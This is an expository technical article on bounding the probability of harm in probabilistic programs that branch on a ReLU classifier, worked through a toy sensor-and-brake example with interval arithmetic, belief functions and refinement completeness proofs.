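# Probability Mass Near a Classifier's Decision Boundary in Programs That Branch on It

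## Programs that branch on a classifier's decision

A probabilistic program draws random values as it runs, and so defines a probability distribution over its runs and results. Statisticians use such programs to state a model and work out what the data imply about it, and engineers use them to simulate situations they cannot predict exactly. Some of these programs contain a neural classifier, a trained network that takes in numbers and returns one of a few labels, and the label selects the code that runs next. For example, the label might determine whether a simulated car brakes or coasts, or whether a simulated bank grants a loan.

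A verifier is software that can prove that a harmful result has at most a certain probability. Because a classifier has infinitely many possible inputs, the verifier checks them one region at a time. The label changes at the decision boundary. Far from the boundary, a whole region has one label, and the verifier can usually prove it. Close to the boundary it often cannot, so it must allow for both labels. The total probability of these doubtful regions is the undecided mass, and because of it the verifier can prove only an interval for the probability of the harmful result, not a single number.

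### What one run draws

A run's trace is the list of random values it draws, in order, and these values are the only source of chance in the run. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) uses traces whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and its example is a program about a lost pedestrian. The pedestrian starts at a random point up to 3 km from home and repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km, in a random direction along the road, until they reach home. In the trace ⟨0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8⟩, the 0.1 puts the start at 0.3 km. The next pair sends the pedestrian 0.2 km away from home, since a direction value of at most 0.5 means "away". The last pair sends them 0.7 km back, which takes them past home and ends the walk.

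That program also contains an observation that a step counter shows about 1.1 km in total. Each run therefore gets a weight based on how well its distance, here 0.9 km, fits the reading. In a program without observations, every trace counts equally, and the probability of a result is the volume of the set of traces that lead to it.

### The running example

The classifiers here are ReLU networks, which alternate weighted sums with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes a binary classifier as a network that computes a score for each of two classes and picks the class with the higher score. The margin g(x) for an input x is one score minus the other, so the sign of g(x) gives the decision, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where g(x) = 0.

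One small program will serve throughout:

```
x1 = uniform(0, 1)
x2 = uniform(0, 1)
g  = ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1) - 0.3
if g >= 0:  harm = flip(0.01)     # brake
else:       harm = flip(0.10)     # coast
return harm
```

The score for braking is the sum of the two ReLUs, and the score for coasting is the constant 0.3. For example, x1 and x2 could be two sensors' readings of the same quantity, in a car that brakes when they disagree too much. The call flip(p) draws a third value u from [0,1] and returns "true" if u < p, which happens with probability p. A trace is therefore a triple ⟨x1, x2, u⟩, a point in the unit cube.

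On ⟨0.9, 0.2, 0.05⟩, the margin is 0.7 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the car brakes. There is no harm because 0.05 is not below the braking threshold of 0.01. On ⟨0.5, 0.4, 0.05⟩, the margin is 0.1 + 0 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the car coasts. Harm follows because 0.05 is below the coasting threshold of 0.10. The third number is the same in both runs, so the outcomes differ only because the classifier's decisions differ.

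The example is small enough to solve exactly. At most one of the two ReLUs is positive for any input, so their sum is |x1 − x2|, and the car brakes exactly when |x1 − x2| ≥ 0.3. In the unit square the decision boundary consists of two parallel line segments, x2 = x1 − 0.3 and x2 = x1 + 0.3. The inputs that lead to braking fill two right triangles, in the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with legs of length 0.7. Hence

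P(brake) = 2 × (0.7 × 0.7)/2 = 0.49, and P(coast) = 0.51.

Harm then has the probability

P(harm) = 0.49 × 0.01 + 0.51 × 0.10 = 0.0049 + 0.0510 = 0.0559.

More than 90% of the harm comes from coasting. The boundary has zero area and therefore zero probability, so using "≥" instead of ">" in the program doesn't change either number. A verifier loses precision because of the strip of inputs around the boundary.

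This calculation is infeasible for a network of realistic size. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and their number can grow very quickly with the number of ReLUs. Boetius and colleagues cite a proof that finding the exact probability of a decision, even for uniform inputs, is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, with no known polynomial-time algorithm. They add that this leaves open which cases can be solved in practice. The difficulty of the exact problem explains why verifiers compute bounds instead.

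### Interval arithmetic on a cell

A cell is one piece of a partition of the input space, usually a box given by a range for x1 and a range for x2. Bound propagation passes the box through the network layer by layer to compute a range guaranteed to contain the margin of every input in the cell. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each quantity with an interval and each operation with a rule for intervals. For a difference, the smallest result is the lower end of the first interval minus the upper end of the second, and the largest is the upper end of the first minus the lower end of the second. Because ReLU never decreases, applying it to both ends of an interval gives the output interval.

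Here are the steps for three cells of side 0.25.

| Quantity | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | [0.75, 1] | [0.5, 0.75] | [0, 0.25] |
| x2 | [0, 0.25] | [0.25, 0.5] | [0, 0.25] |
| x1 − x2 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.25, 0.25] |
| x2 − x1 | [−1, −0.5] | [−0.5, 0] | [−0.25, 0.25] |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.25] |
| ReLU(x2 − x1) | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0.25] |
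| g, by interval arithmetic | [0.2, 0.7] | [−0.3, 0.2] | [−0.3, 0.2] |
| g, true range | [0.2, 0.7] | [−0.3, 0.2] | [−0.3, −0.05] |

On cell A the whole range is positive, so the car brakes on every input in the cell. Cell A is resolved, meaning the verifier has proved a single decision for all of it. The cell has probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so P(brake) is at least 0.0625.

On cell B the margin ranges from −0.3 to 0.2. This range contains zero, so neither program branch can be excluded. More precise arithmetic would not help, because the cell contains both inputs where the car brakes, such as (0.75, 0.25) with margin 0.2, and inputs where it coasts, such as (0.5, 0.5) with margin −0.3. The car brakes on about a third of the cell. A cell that contains both kinds of input is a straddling cell, and no method that returns one verdict for the whole cell can determine which branch the program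 takes. The verifier can only bound the chance of harm between 0.01 and 0.10 for any input there.

Cell C has the same computed range, yet the car coasts on all of it, because two numbers between 0 and 0.25 can never differ by 0.3. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two ReLU terms as if both could reach 0.25 at once, when one of them is always zero. So cell C is unresolved without being straddling. Verifiers have tighter methods for such cases, including DeepPoly and CROWN, which Boetius and colleagues name. These methods bound each layer by linear functions of its inputs. Let d = x1 − x2. On cell C, ReLU(d) is at most (d + 0.25)/2 and ReLU(−d) is at most (−d + 0.25)/2. When these bounds are added, d cancels and the total is at most 0.25, so g is at most −0.05, which resolves cell C. These methods take more computation per cell than interval arithmetic.

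Beutner and colleagues extend the same idea from networks to whole programs. They replace each number in a trace with an interval, run the program on the intervals, and prove that the computed result contains the result of every ordinary run inside the interval trace. Their evaluation can get stuck at an if-statement because, as in cells B and C, the interval is not precise enough to determine which branch the program takes. In the simplest version of their rules, a stuck run contributes no information. They also mention extra rules that over-approximate by allowing for every branch the run might take. A verifier that lets a cell count toward both braking and coasting does the same.

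### Sound bounds and sampling estimates

Lower and upper bounds are sound when they hold with certainty. Running the program many times and counting outcomes takes less computation but gives only an estimate. For the example, ten thousand independent runs would give an estimate within about 0.0045 of the true value, 0.0559, about 95% of the time. Boetius and colleagues distinguish sound verifiers from "probably sound" ones, whose proofs are valid only with a preset probability, and prefer sound verifiers where a mistake would have serious consequences. With independent runs, one at least knows how often the method fails. For programs with observations, the usual samplers approach the right distribution only in the long run, and one generally does not know how long to run them. Beutner and colleagues ran two standard samplers on the pedestrian program, importance sampling in Anglican and Hamiltonian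 Monte Carlo in Pyro, and got clearly different answers. Their sound bounds were tight enough to prove the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo answer wrong, while the importance-sampling answer lay within them. However, their tool considers exponentially many paths through a program and generally struggles when a program draws many random values, so people return to sampling for such programs.

### Who wants a proved limit on harm

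Interest in such bounds within AI safety owes much to a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and others called guaranteed safe AI. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The specification can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. In the running example, the program is the world model, and the specification might be "P(harm) is at most 0.06", which the verifier must prove. The true value is 0.0559, so the specification is met, but a verifier that obtains an upper bound of 0.07 has not proved it.

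Critics have questioned the first and third parts. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the scheme only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. In the example, if real sensor readings are not uniform on [0,1], 0.0559 is correct for the program but wrong for the car, and handling the cells more carefully will not fix it. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) likewise urged extreme scepticism toward claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats.

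Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that a model need not be exact as long as it over-approximates, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do. It may also leave some quantities open within limits. She narrowed the claim to domains with solid scientific understanding, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and she does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. This answers part of the worry about world models, but someone still has to establish that a given model allows for everything the real system might do.

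The programme that grew out of these ideas has since changed course. ARIA, a British public research funder, runs it under the name Safeguarded AI, and Dalrymple was its first director. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so broadening the mathematical toolkit made more sense than paying a team to build specialised models. Ammann, who wrote the current programme thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), concedes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely, but she keeps the technical aim. Her example of a specification is still an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, measured against doing nothing, and models must still be able to contain neural networks, such as a neural controller. Probabilistic programs with neural parts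 fit that description, but they are one candidate among several, and Ammann is betting on a more general, diagram-based language in which many kinds of model can be used together.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes sound upper bounds on the probability that an AI agent violates a security policy when the policy relies on fallible detectors, such as one that looks for personal information. The bounds hold however the detectors' errors are correlated. The method starts from a failure probability for each detector call, so it does not address where a detector's decision boundary lies or how much probability mass is near it.

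The most serious doubt about analysing the network's internals is whether the bounds can be tight enough to be useful. A commenter under Ammann's essay, apparently Hatfield-Dodds himself, called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound approximations are feasible. A bound is vacuous if it holds whatever the classifier does, as "P(harm) is at most 0.10" does in the running example. In the same thread a co-author of the proposal, evidently Steve Omohundro, granted that bounding a network's behaviour with intervals and similar shapes works for simpler networks but is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. He would rather have the AI system supply a proof with each answer and have a small checker inspect it. Even in the easy two-input example, a verifier can prove the limit of 0.06 only if its bound exceeds the exact value by no more than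 0.0041.

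## The undecided region and how it widens the program's answer

Whether a verifier can prove the limit of 0.06 on P(harm) depends on how much of the input square it can resolve. Suppose it divides the square into n × n equal cells, each with side h = 1/n and probability 1/n², and computes a margin range for each cell. A cell is resolved if its whole range is at or above zero or its whole range is below zero. The verifier can then determine the decision on that cell, but not whether that decision is good. All other cells are unresolved, and their total probability is the undecided mass, U.

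U includes straddling cells like cell B, which the verifier has to split, and cells like C, which are unresolved only because interval arithmetic is too coarse. Beutner and colleagues give an extreme example of the second kind, a program that draws one number s and tests whether s − s is positive. The test always fails, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of s as unrelated, so any range of s with nonzero width gives a range containing both negative and positive values. Every cell is therefore unresolved and U is 1, although the decision is the same for every input.

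### Counting cells in the running example

The car brakes when |x1 − x2| ≥ 0.3. For a given cell, let k be the number of steps between its column and its row, so that k = 0 on the diagonal, where x1 and x2 have the same range. On a diagonal cell, |x1 − x2| runs from 0 to h. On any other cell it runs from (k − 1)h to (k + 1)h. On the 4 × 4 grid, where h = 0.25, this gives:

| k | Number of cells | Range of \|x1 − x2\| | Decision |
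|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 to 0.25 | coasts |
| 1 | 6 | 0 to 0.5 | both |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 to 0.75 | both |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 to 1 | brakes |

Ten of the sixteen cells straddle the boundary, so U = 10/16 = 0.625. The ranges are exact, so no method that uses one range per cell can do better.

### Two intervals with different widths

Let B be the mass of the cells where the verifier has proved braking and C the mass where it has proved coasting, so that B + C + U = 1. The car also brakes on some part of the undecided mass, and the verifier knows only that this part is between 0 and U. Hence

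B ≤ P(brake) ≤ B + U = 1 − C.

The width of the interval is exactly U. Boetius and colleagues compute their bounds in this form, starting from 0 and 1, then adding the mass of each newly proved region to the lower bound and subtracting the mass of each newly disproved region from the upper bound. They prove soundness by showing that if every margin range is valid, the proved region lies inside the true one, so its probability cannot be larger.

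The interval for P(harm) follows from the same unknown, with harm rates attached. Take an unresolved cell c with mass m(c), and let a(c) and b(c) be the chances of harm there if the car brakes or coasts. Whatever the classifier does inside the cell, the cell's contribution to P(harm) lies between m(c) times the smaller rate and m(c) times the larger. Resolved cells contribute a fixed amount. Adding up the cells gives

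width of P(harm) = sum over unresolved cells of m(c) × |a(c) − b(c)|.

In the running example, the two branches have harm rates of 0.01 and 0.10 on every input, so the width is 0.09 × U. If a branch's harm rate varied with the input, resolved cells would also add some width, because the verifier would have a range of rates for each one.

| Grid and method | B | C | U | P(brake) | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
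| 4 × 4, interval arithmetic | 0.125 | 0 | 0.875 | [0.125, 1] | [0.0100, 0.0888] |
| 4 × 4, exact ranges | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 | [0.125, 0.750] | [0.0325, 0.0888] |
| 8 × 8, exact ranges | 0.313 | 0.344 | 0.344 | [0.313, 0.656] | [0.0409, 0.0719] |
| 16 × 16, exact ranges | 0.430 | 0.391 | 0.180 | [0.430, 0.609] | [0.0452, 0.0613] |

On the 4 × 4 grid, interval arithmetic leaves the four diagonal cells unresolved because they all behave like cell C. U rises to 0.875 and the lower bound on harm drops to 0.01, a bound that would hold for any classifier. On grids of 8 × 8 and finer, the cells are small enough for interval arithmetic to resolve the diagonal too, and the two methods agree.

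The upper bound is the same in both 4 × 4 rows. An unresolved cell counts toward it as if the car coasted there, and on the diagonal the car does coast, so resolving those cells doesn't change the bound. In this example the upper bound is 0.10 − 0.09 × B, so proving the limit of 0.06 requires B to be at least 0.444. The 16 × 16 grid gives 0.430, which is slightly too low. A 32 × 32 grid gives 0.451 and an upper bound of 0.0594, which proves the limit. For a specification that sets an upper limit on harm, the verifier therefore makes progress by proving where the car takes the safer decision.

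### Three quantities that are easy to confuse with U

The softmax function turns the two scores into a pair of numbers that add to 1, which people often read as the classifier's confidence. With two classes, the number for braking is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is 0.5 exactly on the decision boundary. In the running example, the margin g lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so the softmax value lies between 0.43 and 0.67 for every input. It is within 0.1 of 0.5 on about 91% of the square, yet the 16 × 16 grid leaves only 18% undecided. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the car's decisions, the signs of the margin ranges, or U, but it shrinks the part of the square where the softmax value is within 0.1 of 0.5 to about 1%.

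The probability that an input lies within some fixed distance of the boundary is a closer analogue of U, and the two are related because every point of a straddling cell lies within one cell diagonal of the boundary. But that probability depends only on the classifier and the input distribution. In the running example, it is about 0.20 for a distance of 0.05, whichever verifier one uses. U also depends on the grid and the bounding method, as the table shows. In the s − s program, U is 1 even though there is no boundary.

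Unlike sampling error, U does not shrink with more runs of the program, and the verifier returns the same interval each time it runs on the same grid. The interval also does not represent a bell curve around its midpoint. On the 16 × 16 grid, the midpoint is 0.0532, but the true value of 0.0559 is nearer the upper end because the car coasts on about two thirds of the undecided mass.

### Belief and plausibility

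Dempster–Shafer theory is an older mathematical theory of pairs of bounds like these. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, traces it to Dempster's work on statistical inference and Shafer's 1976 book. The theory assigns probability mass to sets, called focal sets, rather than to points as ordinary probability does, and it doesn't specify how the mass is spread inside each set. Belief in an event is the total mass of the focal sets that lie inside the event, and plausibility is the total mass of the focal sets that overlap it. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, apply the theory to the probability that a network satisfies a safety property.

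In the car example, each cell's margin range becomes a focal set whose mass is the cell's probability. The event "brake" is the set of margins at or above zero. Cell A's range, [0.2, 0.7], lies inside this event and counts toward both belief and plausibility. Cell B's range, [−0.3, 0.2], only overlaps it and counts toward plausibility alone. So the verifier's lower bound on P(brake) is the belief, its upper bound is the plausibility, and U is the difference. Both of Denœux's limiting cases can occur here. If the whole square is one cell, all the mass is on one set that includes both decisions. This is complete ignorance, and the bounds are 0 and 1. If U is zero, belief in each decision is an ordinary probability.

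Bounds for whole programs have the same structure. Beutner and colleagues bound the probability of an event from below by adding the volumes of the interval traces whose result certainly lies in the event, and from above by adding the volumes of those whose result may lie in it. The interval traces must not overlap for the lower bound, or some mass would count twice, and they must cover almost all traces for the upper bound, or some mass would be missing. A grid of cells meets both conditions. On the 16 × 16 grid, the lower bounds for braking and coasting sum to 0.82 and the upper bounds sum to 1.18, whereas the probabilities themselves sum to 1.

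The interval is the tightest possible given only the cells' masses and which cells could go either way. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, describe a setting with the same information, in which an agent picks one of several disjoint sets with known probabilities and then picks a point inside that set by an unknown rule. They show that belief and plausibility are the smallest and largest probabilities consistent with this information. In the running example, the inputs are also uniform inside each cell, so integrating over cell B would show that the car brakes on exactly 32% of it. The verifier does not do this because such integrals are infeasible for large networks.

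Focal sets can also have shapes other than intervals, such as zonotopes. A zonotope is the image of a box under a linear map followed by a shift, and it can represent the dependence of two neurons on the same input. On cell C, this has the same effect as the linear bounds. The dependence on x1 − x2 cancels when the two ReLU terms are added, so the focal set lies entirely outside the braking event, which resolves the cell.

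The width formula for harm is also standard in this theory. The lower expectation of a quantity is the sum, over focal sets, of each set's mass times the quantity's smallest value on that set. The upper expectation uses the largest value instead. *Application of belief functions to medical image segmentation* (2022) gives these definitions for the utility of a decision. The harm rate is 0.01 where the car brakes and 0.10 where it coasts, and P(harm) is the expectation of that rate, so the same two sums give its bounds.

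A fixed limit on harm is a pessimistic rule for acting on an interval, since it tests only the worst case. Denœux reviews less strict rules, such as the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With equal weights, the average for the 16 × 16 grid is 0.0532, below the limit of 0.06. The criterion might be a sensible way to rank two candidate programs, but it doesn't prove that the program meets the limit, because the verifier has not ruled out a value of 0.0613.

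All of this assumes that the verifier knows each cell's probability exactly. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues instead let the mass of each focal set lie in its own range. Belief is then the smallest value over all mass assignments that fit the ranges and sum to 1, and plausibility is the largest. If each cell of the 4 × 4 grid has a probability within 10% of 0.0625, the interval for P(brake) widens slightly, from [0.125, 0.750] to [0.1125, 0.775].

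Not knowing how the inputs depend on each other can widen the program's answer far more. Suppose x1 and x2 are each uniform. The car never brakes if they are always equal, and always brakes if they are always exactly 0.5 apart. Knowing only that each sensor reading is uniform therefore leaves P(brake) anywhere from 0 to 1, however fine the grid. Two sensors that measure the same quantity are surely dependent, so the independence in the example is a strong modelling assumption. For this reason Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues also put bounds on the copula, a function that describes the dependence between variables separately from their individual distributions.

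### Conditioning on what happened

Suppose harm has occurred and an investigator wants to know how likely it is that the car had braked. The exact answer is

P(brake given harm) = 0.0049 / 0.0559 = 0.0877.

On a grid, both the numerator and the denominator are uncertain, and the same undecided cells affect both. For events A and E, Fagin and Halpern prove that the smallest conditional probability consistent with the beliefs is

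Bel(A given E) = Bel(A and E) / [Bel(A and E) + Pl(not A and E)],

where Bel is belief and Pl is plausibility. The largest has the same form with Bel and Pl swapped. On the 16 × 16 grid, harm while braking has probability between 0.00430 and 0.00609, and harm while coasting has probability between 0.0391 and 0.0570. The lower bound is therefore 0.00430/(0.00430 + 0.0570) = 0.070, where the car coasts on every undecided input. The upper bound is 0.00609/(0.00609 + 0.0391) = 0.135, where it brakes on all of them.

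This interval, [0.070, 0.135], is wide relative to the answer. The undecided inputs make up 18% of the square but could account for up to 29% of the harm, because harm is more common where the car coasts.

The formula is useful when the event is the more harmful decision. For P(coast given harm) it gives [0.865, 0.930], and the exact value is 0.912. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately and dividing the two intervals gives [0.637, 1.263], whose upper end exceeds 1. This happens because separate bounds can treat the same undecided inputs as braking in the numerator and coasting in the denominator. Boetius and colleagues combine separately bounded probabilities with interval arithmetic when they verify demographic parity, a fairness criterion under which the rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group must be at least, say, 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. The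 result is sound, but a verifier may need more refinement than it would with a joint calculation.

Dempster's conditioning rule is not safe for this purpose because its interval can exclude the true probability. The rule defines the plausibility of A given E as Pl(A and E)/Pl(E). On the 4 × 4 grid, it puts P(brake given harm) between 0.014 and 0.085, but the true value is 0.0877. Fagin and Halpern's formula gives [0.014, 0.231], which contains the true value.

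The difference arises because Dempster's rule implicitly assumes that whenever a focal set overlaps the condition E, the chosen point is in E. For the car, this means assuming that an undecided input coasts whenever coasting would cause harm. An old puzzle about three prisoners illustrates the assumption. One prisoner, picked at random, will be pardoned, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully names b. The chance that a will be pardoned depends on how the jailer chooses when both b and c will be executed, and it can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If he chooses at random, it is 1/3. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, as though the jailer always named b when he could.

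Observations can also move probability toward the boundary, so a grid that seems adequate before the data arrive may be far too coarse afterwards. Suppose a log records that the two sensors disagreed by between 0.25 and 0.35. Such inputs have probability 0.14, of which 0.126 lies in the undecided cells of the 16 × 16 grid. Given the observation, the undecided share rises from 18% to 90%, and the verifier can prove only that the car braked with probability between 0.10 and 1. The exact value is 0.48. In programs with observations, like the pedestrian program, the weights have the same effect.

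### Rare events

The error in a bound matters relative to the size of what it bounds. An interval of width 0.016 is informative about a probability of 0.0559 but useless for a probability of one in ten thousand. To prove that P(harm) is at most some target, the verifier must fit the harm from the resolved cells and the worst case for the undecided ones under that target. It therefore needs, at the very least,

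U × (harm rate of the worse program branch) ≤ target.

Now suppose the car brakes only when the sensors disagree by 0.99 or more, braking always causes harm, and coasting never does. The braking region consists of two corner triangles with a total area of 0.0001. On the 16 × 16 grid, only the two corner cells are unresolved, so U is 0.0078, much less than before. But the upper bound on harm is 78 times the true value, and the lower bound is zero, so the verifier cannot prove that harm is possible.

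Proving a limit of 0.001 with equal cells requires a 45 × 45 grid, where the two corner cells together have a mass of 0.00099. If braking in those corners caused harm only one time in ten, the 16 × 16 grid would be enough, with an upper bound of 0.00078. Splitting just the two corner cells would take much less computation than using a finer grid everywhere.

Conditioning on a rare event makes the problem worse. Fagin and Halpern's formula requires the belief in the condition to be above zero, and on the 16 × 16 grid the belief in harm is zero. The bounds therefore give no information about the probability that the first sensor read higher, given harm, although by symmetry it is one half.

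### Equal harm, abstention and random decisions

If both program branches have the same harm rate, U does not widen the interval for P(harm). For example, if both rates are 0.05, P(harm) is 0.05 on any grid, even one with a single cell. P(brake) still has an interval of width U, so the same analysis can be exact for P(harm) and vacuous for P(brake). U widens the interval for P(harm) only where the branches' harm rates differ on undecided cells. A boundary through a region where braking and coasting are equally safe adds no width, even if the two decisions differ greatly elsewhere. This holds only if the rates are known exactly. If the verifier can only bound one branch's rate between 0.03 and 0.06 and the other's between 0.04 and 0.07, each undecided cell adds its mass times 0.04 to the width, even when the true rates are equal.

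The program could also abstain on close calls. Suppose the car hands control to the driver when the margin is between −0.04 and 0.04, so that |x1 − x2| is between 0.26 and 0.34, and the driver's harm rate is 0.02. This may well make the car safer, but it does not remove the undecided region, because the program now has two boundaries, one between coasting and handing over and one between handing over and braking, each with its own strip of doubtful cells. U rises from 0.180 to 0.258 on the 16 × 16 grid and roughly doubles, from 0.043 to 0.088, on a 64 × 64 grid.

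Abstention barely changes the interval for P(harm), which widens from 0.0039 to 0.0041 on the 64 × 64 grid. It splits the single step in the harm rate, from 0.10 to 0.01, into steps of 0.08 and 0.01, which add up to the same 0.09. If the driver never caused harm, the steps would be 0.10 and 0.01, and the interval would be wider than without abstention.

Abstention does help if the program hands control to the driver exactly when the input lies in a cell of the 16 × 16 grid that the verifier left unresolved. The abstention region is then a union of boxes with known probability, so nothing is left undecided and P(harm) is exactly 0.0470. However, the driver takes over in 18% of cases, compared with 11% under the margin rule, and the program has to store the list of unresolved cells.

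Randomising the decision removes the jump at the boundary, but it may not narrow the verifier's bounds on P(brake). Suppose there is one input x, uniform on [0, 1], and the probability of braking rises linearly from 0 at x = 0.3 to 1 at x = 0.7. A verifier that splits [0, 1] into ten equal cells and keeps one constant lower and upper bound per cell finds four cells on which the braking probability rises by 0.25. The bounds on P(brake) are therefore 4 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.1 apart. A hard switch at x = 0.55 gives the same width, because it falls inside one cell of mass 0.1.

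The widths match because the rises in the separate cells add up to 1 for any switch that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the input range. With n equal cells, the width is therefore always 1/n. A hard switch also gives 1/n, or 0 if it falls on the edge between two cells. The randomised program draws an extra uniform number v and brakes if v is below the braking probability. When its trace is taken to include both the input and v, the program has a hard boundary along the curve of the braking probability.

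Randomising helps only if the verifier uses better bounds. If it bounds the braking probability on each cell with straight lines instead of constants, and integrates those lines exactly, the sloped part of this example adds no width to the answer and P(brake) is exactly 0.5. Straight lines cannot remove the width caused by a hard switch inside a cell, because any two lines that bound the jump leave a gap between them.

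## When refinement can shrink the undecided mass to zero

In the running example, exact ranges on finer grids reduce U from 0.625 to 0.344 to 0.180. In the s − s program, U stays at 1 however small the cells are. Boetius and colleagues prove a completeness theorem for questions about a single network, and Beutner and colleagues prove one for whole probabilistic programs. Both theorems show that, under certain conditions, refinement eventually makes sound bounds as tight as one wants.

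### Three premises and a proof

The theorem about networks rests on three premises, stated here for the margin g.

- **The decision boundary has probability zero.** That is, P(g(x) = 0) = 0.
- **The margin bounds are convergent.** As a cell shrinks to a point, the width of its computed margin range goes to zero. If the cell is a single point, the width is zero.
- **Refinement reaches everything.** The verifier eventually selects every unresolved cell of positive probability, and its splits shrink the cells in every dimension.

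From these premises Boetius and colleagues conclude that the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a decision both converge to the true value, so U goes to zero. They argue by contradiction, but there is also a direct proof:

1. Take any input x whose margin is not zero, say g(x) = 0.2.
2. As long as the cell containing x is unresolved, the verifier keeps returning to it and splitting it, so the cell shrinks toward x.
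3. The width of the computed range therefore falls below 0.2 at some point. The range contains 0.2, because the bounds are valid, so its lower end is now above zero and the cell is resolved. The same reasoning works for negative margins.
4. Resolved cells stay resolved, so each undecided region lies inside the one before it. By step 3, the only inputs that can remain in all of these regions have g(x) = 0. (Cells of probability zero may also remain, but they add nothing to U.)
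5. When regions are nested in this way, their probabilities converge to the probability of the part they all share. That is at most P(g(x) = 0), which is zero.

In the running example, interval arithmetic gives a range of width exactly 2h on every cell of side h. The input (0.9, 0.2) has margin 0.4, so its cell is resolved once h is below 0.2. The input (0.5, 0.4) has margin −0.2 and needs h below 0.1. No single grid resolves every input off the boundary, because some have margins arbitrarily close to zero. The proof only requires that each of these inputs is eventually resolved as h shrinks.

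Any ReLU network satisfies the second premise if the verifier uses interval arithmetic. The width of a weighted sum is at most the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, and ReLU never widens an interval. The final width is therefore at most a constant times the width of the cell. The constant can be enormous for a deep network, but any constant is enough for convergence. Boetius and colleagues prove that CROWN's linear bounds are convergent too.

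The premise is slightly stronger than the proof requires, since step 3 applies to one input at a time. Suppose a unit in the network outputs 1 if x1 exceeds x2 and 0 otherwise, and the margin is that output minus 0.5. In every cell that crosses the diagonal x1 = x2, the margin's range has width 1 however small the cell is, so the bounds do not converge there. But the diagonal has zero area and every other input is eventually decided, so U still goes to zero.

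### When the limit equals the true value

Bounds that converge to the exact value may still fail to prove a true statement. In the running example, P(harm) is exactly 0.0559, and its upper bound is 0.10 − 0.09 × B. Finitely many boxes cannot fill the two braking triangles, so B stays below 0.49 and the upper bound stays above 0.0559. A verifier could therefore run forever without proving that P(harm) is at most 0.0559. It can prove that P(harm) is at most 0.056 with a 1000 × 1000 grid, which gives an upper bound of 0.05596.

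For this reason Boetius and colleagues also assume that the quantity they compare with zero, here the limit minus P(harm), is not exactly zero. Under that assumption, their procedure proves or disproves the statement in finite time. The assumption is mild for a safety limit, because an engineer can slightly loosen a limit that a system meets exactly, and the model of the world is unlikely to be accurate enough for such a small change to matter.

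### Choosing which cell to split, and how

The third premise is about the search, and a poor search can stall on an easy problem. Suppose the verifier cuts the unit square into quarters, each containing both decisions, and then always splits the smallest unresolved cell. It keeps splitting cells along one piece of the boundary and never returns to the other three quarters, so U stays at or above 0.75.

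Boetius and colleagues select the cells with the largest probability and prove that this rule reaches every cell of positive probability. At any time, only finitely many cells have more probability than a given cell. The verifier resolves or splits each of them, and the probabilities of the pieces shrink toward zero, so the verifier eventually selects the given cell.

The proof assumes that continuous inputs have a probability density, which means that no single point has positive probability. Without this assumption, the rule can fail. Suppose that with probability 0.3 a fault makes the sensors read exactly (0.3, 0), where the margin is zero, and that otherwise the readings are uniform. A verifier that quarters one cell at a time will always pick the cell containing that point, since its probability never falls below 0.3, while each of the other three quarters from the first split has only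 0.175. U therefore never falls below 0.825, although only 0.3 of it comes from the fault.

How the verifier splits a cell also matters. If it always cuts along x1 and never along x2, the cells become thin strips on which x2 still runs from 0 to 1. For any x1, some values of x2 are equal to it and others are at least 0.5 away, so every strip contains both decisions and U stays at 1. Halving the longest side of a cell avoids this problem. The paper's formal condition requires only that each side eventually become shorter in some descendant cell, but its convergence proof relies on the sides shrinking to zero, which the longest-side rule guarantees. A greedy splitting rule did best in the paper's experiments, but the theorem does not cover it unless the verifier also halves the longest side at regular intervals.

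### Completeness for whole programs

Beutner and colleagues use interval traces, which serve as cells, to bound probabilistic programs that can have many guards (the conditions of if-statements), loops, and weights from observations. They prove that if a program terminates with probability 1, then for any ε > 0 there is a countable set of non-overlapping interval traces that covers almost all runs and gives lower and upper bounds that are both within ε of the true value.

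The theorem places two conditions on the primitive functions, the built-in operations from which a program computes its values. One is boxwise continuity, which means that the function's domain can be divided into countably many boxes, with the function continuous on each. This allows jumps, as in a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer.

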